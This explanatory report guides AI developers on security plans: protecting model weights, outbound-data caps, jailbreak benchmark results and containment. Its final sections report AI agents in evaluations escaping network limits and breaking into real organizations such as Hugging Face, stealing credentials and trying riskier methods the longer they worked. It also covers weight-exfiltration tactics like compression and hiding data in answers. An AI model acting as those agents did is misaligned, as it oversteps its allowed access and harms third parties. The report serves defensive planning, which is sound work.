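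Chips and staff have long lead times too. Thiergart and colleagues note that security features in AI chips take years to develop, so a buyer has to influence the manufacturer during design. Vetting programs need investigators, legal advice and a supply of candidates who have passed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL5 facilities to require specialized construction, accreditation and perhaps government coordination, which can also take years.

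The developer therefore has to act on a forecast of whether it will need SL5. If it prepares unnecessarily, it wastes money, but if it needs SL5 and isn't ready, it must either stop work on the model or continue with protection it knows is too weak.

The task force behind the draft standard proposes preparing the slow parts now and leaving the rest until the need is clear. It wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Even that may be too late, because according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not be in place before AI research becomes automated unless companies and governments change course. The institute hosts the task force, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but the long lead times are hard to dispute.

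### The dispute over SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo agrees that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model while defending it against a priority operation by a top state. The two sides disagree about whether to attempt that level of security.

Advocates start with what attackers have already stolen. RAND lists severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, and describes Operation Aurora, a targeted phishing campaign that exposed trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, said that an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

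These cases are better evidence for SL3 than for SL5. A company needs protection against phishing and departing employees whatever it thinks about the threat from top-priority state operations, and none of the breaches RAND names involved a state taking a frontier model's weights. The best reply from SL5's advocates is that the most capable operations stay hidden, sometimes for years, so the public record understates what states can do.

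Nevo also argues that companies will spend too little even if they acknowledge the threat, because others would bear much of the harm and competitors may not match the expense. Anthropic's recent policy change fits this argument. The AI policy research group GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It gives a RAND security level as an example.

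Critics worry most about lost research speed. In RAND's interviews, the most contested measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would damage productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts said weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart concedes that government-style compartments would reduce productivity too much and that US security clearances take too long. She also says it is an open question whether a company could still run a model for users at SL5.

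She and Nevo both propose developing the tools now and deploying them only when a model justifies the cost. Nevo says that having this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly true of researchers' daily work, but he estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommends starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites, and he would have the government own the full-scale facilities.

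Other critics doubt that SL5 would work at any price. RAND heard from experts both that SL3 controls already suffice against every attacker and that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The draft standard leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against a state.

Advocates can reply that partial success is still useful because, as Thiergart argues, better security would at least make attacks much more expensive. A state that has to spend $1 billion and several years on one model may choose another target, or get the model after it has lost much of its value. This is a good reason to fund pilots and preparations that take a long time. It is a much weaker reason to require SL5 by a fixed date, since nobody has yet shown that a company can reach SL5.

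### If an open model will soon be as good

Another objection applies to every level of weight security. If a developer in China or elsewhere publishes a comparable model a few months later, anyone can download that model for free, even though the first company spent heavily to protect its own.

The objection is correct that securing a model's weights only delays others from getting its capabilities. How useful the delay is depends on what people can do with it. Six months could be valuable if software companies use the time to repair the flaws that a new model can find. Open and closed models should also be compared on specific dangerous capabilities rather than overall, because an open model could match a closed one at writing software and still be much worse at designing a pathogen. And a developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, so the gap between public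 releases can understate the developer's lead.

Thiergart replies that rivals who have caught up would have more reason to sabotage each other. If two countries were close to automating AI research, one could corrupt the other's training data or quietly degrade its model, and an open copy elsewhere would not repair the damage. Her suggestion that the loser might never catch up is speculative, but publishing one model would indeed not protect another from tampering. She adds that other capable states would still have reasons to attack.

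A plan should include what the developer will do when an open model matches its own. The developer could relax the older model's protection against theft, keep its defenses against tampering, and move its strongest protection to the next model. If open models always caught up within weeks, spending billions to prevent theft would be hard to justify.

### An example: a model that helps with cyberattacks

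Suppose a developer expects to train a model next year that can find and exploit software flaws as well as an experienced professional. This is realistic, since the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of these skills.

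The developer chooses SL4 for the weights, from the start of training, and ISL3 for the methods that produced the model's cyber skills. Criminal groups would gain a great deal from stealing the weights, because they have few experts and a stolen copy would have no account checks or monitoring. This is enough to require SL3. Intelligence services already employ experts, but the model would let them attack many more targets at once. That gain could easily justify one of their standard operations, so the weights need SL4.

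The developer decides against SL5 for now. It can't reach SL5 by next year, and a state that already has 1,000 specialists probably wouldn't make this model one of its few top priorities. In case a later model needs SL5, the developer reserves a suitable site and begins talks with its chip supplier. Under the plan, if SL4 is late, the developer will postpone training rather than begin at SL3.

Evidence that the model could do most AI research by itself would favor SL5, as would a government warning that a top state had made the company a priority target. If another developer published a model with equal cyber skills, SL3 might be enough for the weights.

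Better AI could also make attackers stronger. RAND defines its attacker classes by people and money, and its scores describe what was feasible in 2024. If one criminal with a good model can do what used to take ten professionals, an attacker with a $10,000 budget may be able to mount an operation that once cost $1 million. The developer should therefore reassess its attackers whenever a much stronger model appears, whether its own or someone else's.

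## Writing the part on protecting model weights

Once a developer has decided which attackers to defend against, it can list the controls that should stop them. A sensible plan starts with finding every copy of the weights, then restricts who can reach them and how much data can leave, and then tests the result. The order matters because two-person approval protects only the copies the company knows about, and a limit on network traffic achieves little if an employee can walk out with a drive.

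There is little public evidence on how much each control reduces theft, partly because companies seldom disclose failed attacks. The case for most controls rests on expert judgment and long use in other industries. Limits on outbound data are the main exception, because anyone can calculate how long a theft would take under a given limit.

### Finding the copies and cutting their number

An inventory should list every copy of the weights, including backups, fine-tuned versions, snapshots saved during training and copies at cloud providers. Each entry needs a location, a responsible person and a deletion date. This guards against the simplest theft, in which an intruder finds a forgotten copy. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centers.

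An inventory takes mostly staff time, though it somewhat irritates researchers who used to copy files freely. It is also one of the easier controls to check, because the company can scan its systems for weight files and count the copies missing from the inventory.

The next step is to delete surplus copies and reduce the number of people with access to the rest. This leaves an attacker fewer copies to steal and fewer people to bribe or deceive. Most staff can do their work by sending the model questions. Those who study its internal workings need to read the weights, so restricting access will slow their work. Keeping fewer copies also makes an accidental loss more serious, so the plan should specify how many backups the company keeps and where.

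### Approval by two people and narrow interfaces

Two-person approval stops a lone employee, or an intruder with one employee's password, from exporting weights. It fails if two people conspire or if a software flaw lets someone skip the approval step. The strongest version splits the decryption key between two people, so neither can decrypt the weights alone. Anthropic requires two people to authorize access to its weights and describes this as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations.

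The main drawbacks are that getting approval takes time and giving it can become automatic. An engineer repairing a failed server at 3 a.m. has to wake a colleague, and a colleague who gets 20 requests a day may approve them all without reading them. A company can measure how often this happens by sending false requests and counting how many are approved. It can also rotate the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

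A hardened interface lets a person or program use the model but not copy it. For example, it might accept a question and return an answer but have no function for reading the weights. The servers behind it should run only approved software, so that an intruder can't install a copying tool. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 goes further. It bans interactive coding on machines that hold the weights and requires engineers to test and sign every program before it runs there.

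Having to use the weights through an interface makes work harder for researchers, who often work by changing a line of code and seeing what happens. The draft therefore lets them run quick experiments elsewhere on the company's secure network. An interface also protects the weights only as long as it has no serious flaws, so the plan should specify who looks for flaws and how often.

### Limiting outbound data

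Model weights are much larger than most of a model's answers, which gives the defender an unusual advantage. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A cap on outbound data therefore works even against attacks the company has not anticipated, as long as the data has no other way out.

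A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send that file in about 27 minutes. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 20 days. Companies often store weights less precisely to run models more cheaply, and using 4 bits for each parameter instead of 16 cuts the file size and both transfer times to a quarter.

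| Outbound limit | 2 bytes per parameter (2 terabytes) | 4 bits per parameter (500 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 5 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 500 days |

Even the right-hand column may be too optimistic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. The experiments used small models, so the factor of 100 is uncertain for a frontier model. If it held, the 2-terabyte file would shrink to 20 gigabytes, and a thief could remove it in 20 days under the strictest cap in the table.

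Slowing a theft gives the company more time to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' simplified model, a company has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so the thief finishes a transfer lasting *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, the thief succeeds about 95 percent of the time when the transfer takes five days, 82 percent when it takes 20 days, and less than 1 percent when it takes 500 days. Real detection rates are unknown and vary from day to day, but the calculation shows why a cap and good monitoring work much better together than either does alone.

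A developer can calculate its cap from the size of the smallest useful copy of the model and how long a stolen copy would stay valuable. If a stolen model would stay valuable for a year and the smallest useful copy is 500 gigabytes, the cap has to be below about 1.4 gigabytes a day. If the smallest useful copy is 20 gigabytes, the cap falls to about 55 megabytes a day. The plan should state the assumed size and lifetime along with the cap, because better compression would make the cap too loose.

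The cap must also cover the total data leaving all sites that hold the weights. Twenty data centers, each limited to 100 gigabytes a day, could together leak the whole 2-terabyte file in one day.

### Why customer servers need a different limit

A server that answers customers has to send data out all day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that providers often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centers. For example, a company that sends 50 million answers a day at about 4 kilobytes each would send out about 200 gigabytes. A daily cap of 1 gigabyte would let it answer about 250,000 requests, or one in every 200, and pictures or video would reach the cap much faster.

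An intruder who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose a check that makes this much slower. A language model picks each word partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. A separate trusted server repeats the computation with the same seed and tests whether an honest copy of the model would plausibly have given the same answer. The test has to tolerate small differences between machines, so an intruder can still hide a little data, but larger changes stand out.

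In the researchers' experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited the intruder to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. They calculate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. The result is promising, but they tested only open models of up to 30 billion parameters, and the protection depends on keeping the checking server secure. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the method.

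Developers can also reduce how much data they need to send. Text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing answers before sending them allows a lower cap without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a layered design in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. This would protect the stronger model well, but it may make the product worse, and customers might reject it.

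A plan should therefore set at least two limits. Systems that hold a model still in training or internal use can have a very low limit. Servers that handle customer requests need a higher one, along with compression, checks on the model's answers and closer monitoring.

### Encryption in use and the supply chain

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute an answer. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. It is most useful against an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, or a dishonest employee of a cloud provider. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer can require proof of which software the chip is running.

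Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips are not secure enough for what SL5 would require. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor as well as the AI chip, and manufacturers do not promise that the hardware will withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several permitted operations. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the developer does not have to trust the main processor. Much of the cost of getting such features into commercial chips comes from negotiating early with manufacturers.

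A chip can also arrive with a hidden flaw. Supply-chain checks include listing suppliers, inspecting components and testing whether security features work. For links between sites, the SL5 draft requires data to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. Using two devices raises costs and complicates repairs.

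The draft also asks developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. This should reveal a feature that fails on every chip, but is unlikely to catch tampering with only a few. If someone altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the company tested 100 at random, it would have about a 10 percent chance of testing an altered one. For SL4 and SL5, buyers also need some control over how the manufacturer designs, builds and ships the chips.

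### Insiders and buildings

An insider-threat program is meant to stop employees who have been bribed, threatened or planted, and to catch warning signs in people who were honest when they joined. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a detailed background form based on the US government's, and people at the top two levels also have verified interviews. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level accept restrictions that apply after they leave.

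Some evidence supports monitoring employees' behavior as well as their computers. In a passage the draft reproduces, NIST, the US standards agency, says that some insider crimes often follow visible problems at work, such as continuing conflicts with colleagues. But many employees with such problems are no threat, so a careless program will damage trust and drive people away. State privacy law may also restrict monitoring, and the draft lists California and Illinois as places where this is unresolved. Companies also cannot search government intelligence files when they vet someone.

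Physical security stops people from carrying out drives, tapping cables or attaching devices to servers. The SL5 draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. It specifies secure areas with interlocking double doors, no wireless equipment and alarms that guards must answer within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the company stores the material. Shielding blocks radio signals that an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct information. For racks that process the most sensitive models, the draft specifies 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts an escaping signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

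These controls are among the most expensive and are hard to add to a finished building. A developer defending against criminals and insiders needs much less, mainly locked equipment, guards, cameras and a ban on personal storage devices. The intelligence rules come from long government experience, but the draft would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and it doesn't settle whether such certification gives real assurance.

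### Detecting theft and testing the defenses

An outbound limit slows a leak, but how useful the extra time is depends on how well the company can detect the leak and respond. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks by speed. A very fast leak can finish before anyone reacts, for instance if 10,000 compromised servers each send a small piece. A leak lasting days or weeks gives staff a chance to intervene, while one lasting months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model. The company therefore needs automatic shutoffs for fast leaks and trained people for slower ones.

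The plan should name who may disconnect a system without asking for permission. The main drawback is false alarms, each of which may interrupt service to paying customers or a long training run. If the company agrees in advance which signals justify disconnecting a system, the engineer on duty doesn't have to weigh lost revenue during an attack.

After a theft, a developer will want to prove that a model found elsewhere is its own. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights and found it cheap and reasonably robust. The mark can help investigators trace a copy, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using that copy.

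Outside red-teaming, in which the company hires experts to attack its systems, is the best direct test of the whole arrangement. The company can look for weaknesses by asking them to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not do it with the time and money it had. A two-month test costing $300,000 is a fair imitation of a criminal group but gives little evidence of whether the defenses would stop an SL4 attacker with a year and $10 million.

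### The SL5 draft as a source of controls

Thiergart and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public set of controls for protecting model weights from top state attackers. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a general catalog of security and privacy controls. It keeps the catalog's text and adds instructions for AI companies. The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families and concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, which take a long time to put in place.

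| Control | What the base text requires | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), preventing data theft | Prevent unauthorized removal of data and test this at intervals the organization chooses | A hardware limit on data leaving the isolated systems that hold weights |
| PE-2(3), entry without an escort | Limit entry to people with a clearance, a formal authorization or a need for access | Only staff at the highest sensitivity level may enter alone, and two authorized people must always be present |
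| SC-8(5), protected cables | Use a physically protected cable system that the organization specifies | Protected cables for all traffic from those systems that leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted |

(In the second row, "alone" means without an escort, since a second authorized person still has to be there.)

The first row shows the difference best. Under the base text, a company could rely entirely on software that looks for suspicious transfers. The SL5 draft requires a physical limit that still works when the software fails to detect a theft. It also describes ways to work within the limit, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from an answer before sending it. But it gives no figure for the limit and no minimum frequency for the tests. One company could choose 1 gigabyte a day and another 500, and both could say they had followed the draft.

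This revision leaves out more than numbers. It does not yet map its requirements to the existing government baselines that contain most of the other controls SL5 needs. The most important of these baselines is Impact Level 6, which the US Defense Department uses for cloud systems that hold classified information. The draft also lacks controls for misaligned AI and does not specify whether the weights need their own rack, room or building.

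A larger gap is that the draft does not cover serving customers. Its network has no outside connections and no parts that the public can reach, which suits a company using a model only for its own research. A company that also sells access to the model needs a second design for its customer servers, because a thief would go after the less protected copy.

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI systems. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and was still collecting comments on an outline for one overlay in February 2026. For now, a developer can use individual controls from the SL5 draft and fill in the missing values. The developer should not describe its systems as "SL5 compliant", because the published draft covers only part of what SL5 requires.

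### What leading developers promise

Leading developers now promise much less than SL5, and their promises are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) says the company will maintain or improve its protections at ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's own scale. When the company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls included two-person authorization, approved-software lists and early limits on outbound data.

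The policy mentions RAND's SL4 only in its industry-wide recommendations, as roughly the security level that models able to automate AI research would probably require. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and thorough logging of its AI development. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had selected and begun two of these research projects by April 2026. The roadmap's goals are public targets and, in the policy's words, "not hard commitments".

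OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet the California law and the EU Code, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new framework has a separate section on security. A secondhand account, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, says that the controls follow ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether controls worked over a period. Both are useful, but neither shows whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

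Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described tighter network access and permissions across the company's research systems. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had asked OpenAI to state which attackers it meant to withstand and to adopt a rule making it hard even for staff to download weights. Both would be worth adding to the new version.

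Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale, with a target of "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. This target is easier to understand than a list of controls, but it does not show what protection the company has achieved. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. Her estimate was a personal impression and is now old, but she works with many of the people who run these defenses.

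Readers also need to check which document contains a promise, because a strong promise in a voluntary policy may not be part of the plan that state law requires the company to follow. Anthropic says it handles the specific requirements of laws such as California's in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI has also separated its legal document from its broader voluntary one.

### Writing a commitment that someone can test

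OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its unreleased weights and other research infrastructure. The statement appeared in a public update on voluntary commitments, where general language is normal. In a security plan it would be nearly worthless, because almost any spending would satisfy it, so nobody could tell when the company had fallen short.

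A testable commitment names an owner, a measure and a date. For an outbound limit, a plan could say:

> From March 1, 2027, the vice president for infrastructure security will keep the total data leaving all systems that hold the weights of Model A at or below 1 gigabyte a day, as recorded by the hardware limiters. If the total exceeds 1 gigabyte, the vice president will disconnect those systems within 15 minutes and tell the board within 24 hours. Only the chief executive and the chief security officer, acting together, may raise the limit, and they must record their reason.

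If the records for March 14 show 3 gigabytes and the systems stayed connected until evening, the company has broken its commitment. An assessor doesn't need to decide whether its security was "appropriate". The sentence also keeps anyone from getting around the limit by splitting transfers among systems or quietly raising it. Other controls need to be written just as specifically.

| Control | Vague sentence | Testable sentence |
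|---|---|---|
| Inventory | "We maintain visibility over our model weights." | "From April 1, 2027, the head of model storage will scan all company systems each month, report the number of unlisted copies to the chief security officer, and delete or register each one within 24 hours." |
| Two-person approval | "We use appropriate access controls." | "From February 1, 2027, the key server will release weight keys only after two people from different teams approve. The head of identity systems will send ten false requests each quarter and report how many succeed." |
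| Outside red-teaming | "We regularly test our defenses." | "By June 30, 2027, the chief security officer will have an outside firm spend ten weeks trying to remove a 2-terabyte dummy file. The company will close every route the firm finds within 60 days or take the affected system offline." |

Some company documents already include dates for their goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a goal to improve internal testing of its misuse safeguards, with a target date of January 1, 2027. The company marked it complete on October 6, 2026. Companies should record weight-security goals the same way, with a target date and the date each goal was marked complete.

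State law binds a company to its plan, so the company should promise only what it has already rehearsed and label anything more ambitious as a target. For example, a company that usually disconnects systems in 5 minutes can safely commit to doing so within 15.

A developer could reasonably redact the exact limit and the date of a test. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) accept such omissions in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, especially if auditors can see the missing details. They also recommend recording which options the developer considered and why it chose the ones it did. The developer could then state in the public plan that a daily limit exists, who is responsible for it and when it took effect, and keep the figure and its calculation in the full version.

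## Writing the part on deployment safeguards and containment

Besides protecting the weights from theft, the plan needs two sets of measures for the copies of a model that the developer runs for its customers and its own research. Deployment safeguards keep people from using the model to cause serious harm. Containment keeps the model from doing things nobody authorized, especially during training and testing, when the developer may have switched off the deployment safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious containment failures in 2026.

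### Listing the harms and the ways to reach the model

The plan should begin with a list of harms, each specific enough that a tester can write requests for it, such as "help with making a biological weapon" rather than "misuse." The list should also cover more than catastrophic risk, which is all the state laws require. None of the 2026 incidents came near the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the legal definition, so a developer that planned only for harms on that scale could publish a complete plan that addressed none of them.

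Beside each harm, the plan should list every way of reaching the model: the public app, the interface that businesses build on, early-access partners, contractors, employees, automated tests and training runs. Companies do overlook some of these. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A general promise to run such filters would have been partly untrue for eleven months, and no reader of the plan could have known. A separate line for contractors, naming someone responsible for it, would have given that person a reason to check.

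### Safeguards for people who use the model

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. To test it, the developer can give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and count how many it answers. The developer should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that won't help a biology teacher will create pressure to loosen the safeguard.

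Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers also screen the model's intermediate reasoning and internal signals, which can reveal a harmful answer before the user sees it. A developer should test a classifier on harmful answers that the model has already produced, because the model's refusals would otherwise hide how much the classifier misses.

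Identity checks and tiered access let the developer give verified users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. Anthropic, for instance, gives selected partners Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers get Claude Fable 5 with them. Staff can test the checks by applying with false credentials and by looking for former partners who still have access. The developer has to keep monitoring approved users too, because anyone who steals one of their accounts gets the less protected model.

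Monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests, such as a dangerous project split into 50 harmless-looking questions. Staff can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. To test both steps, a company can have a team imitate a misuse campaign and measure how many hours staff take to close the account. It should also record how soon the team gets back in under another name.

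The developer should test the layers together as well as separately. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous request in ten. About one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does if they all miss the same requests.

### FAR.AI's minimum standard

Version 1.0 of the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published by the research organization FAR.AI, tests whether a model resists widely known jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then built 1,500 jailbreaks from known techniques. They assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

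A jailbreak counts as "universal" if it gets substantial harmful help on at least 75 percent of the requests in one field. A model passes if the testers find no universal jailbreak in any field. Two of the four flagship models passed in the week of July 13, 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found at random (of 1,000) | Found by the expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
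| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Failing this test is strong evidence of weak safeguards, since other companies already use defenses that hold up against the same techniques. The researchers acknowledge that passing is much weaker evidence of strong safeguards, because the test leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies and doesn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. The automated graders also missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a sample. The cost estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

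Sample size is another limit. Even if 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 combinations might work.

The 75 percent threshold is also too lenient for a release decision. A jailbreak that got help on 70 percent of the biology requests would not count against the model. FAR.AI set the threshold high so that a few badly written requests couldn't change the result. That makes sense for a public ranking, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should use a much lower threshold.

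Developers should repeat the test for every new version and in every field. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology for the older Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, the newer model did about as badly as the older one or worse.

### Results that block or withdraw a release

Most companies' plans have been vague about what happens after a bad test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 plans against 65 criteria. Anthropic's plan scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are not surprising, and several companies have since revised their plans. The wording of the plans is more worrying than the scores, because companies often wrote "may consider" or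 "as appropriate" about decisions as serious as pausing development, and promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them.

Stelling and colleagues favor commitments that pair a level of dangerous ability with a required level of safeguards. If a model reaches that level of ability, the company pauses until the safeguards reach theirs. For example, a plan could say that once a model can help a novice through the difficult steps of growing a dangerous virus, the company will release it only if no tested jailbreak gets harmful answers to more than 5 percent of biology requests.

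The plan also needs a rule for handling problems that appear after release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch off one feature, limit it to verified users or withdraw the whole model. It can't do this with weights it has published. The plan should state how quickly the company will restrict the model after confirming a failure, and how long it will wait for a repair before withdrawing the model.

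Someone other than the head of the product should make that decision. Most of the plans Stelling and colleagues read did not mention an executive dedicated to risk. Outside testers also help, because they have less reason to want a passing result. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits two government testing bodies with materially improving the security of the company's systems.

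### Why containment needs its own heading

GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test at about the same time as copies of it took part in a break-in at another company. These events are consistent because FAR.AI tested the product that customers use, while the break-in came from an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards. An unreleased research model did most of the breaking in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

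Developers have good reason to reduce safeguards in such tests, because they want to know what the model can do if the safeguards fail. But the test environment must then contain the model without relying on those safeguards. This is hardest with agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and sometimes visiting websites. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were especially weak and often amounted to a list of research topics.

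### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software and was connected to the internet. On July 8, they used that service to reach the internet.

Between July 11 and 13, agents looking for answers to the test broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused a customer's account at an unnamed company and took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

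The network limits failed first, but OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of test, and they advised that it could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back online the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response.

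Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI received another alert on July 19 and told Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI informed the public on July 21.

OpenAI has since put high-risk agents in more isolated environments behind two separate layers of network limits. It has also expanded automated monitoring of what agents do and how they reason. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, after tuning its monitoring to this kind of behavior.

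OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore doesn't cover the missed warnings in May and June.

The test itself made trouble more likely by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. A containment plan should therefore require someone to check that a task is solvable, and it should give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

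### Anthropic's three breached organizations, and a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its test records on July 23. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. All three occurred in tests that an outside firm, Irregular, built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As in OpenAI's test, the usual cyber safeguards were off.

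In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and accessed several hundred rows of data at a company with the same name as the fictional target. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it collected to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization through its website and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

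Anthropic tried to notify all three organizations on July 27 but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious. No human team could have read 9.2 million records, so a plan that promises "human review" of test logs should specify which logs people will read.

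In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single defense, the setup of the test environment. It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside testers and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now block internet access by default, verify this before every test, state which targets are off limits and monitor the test live.

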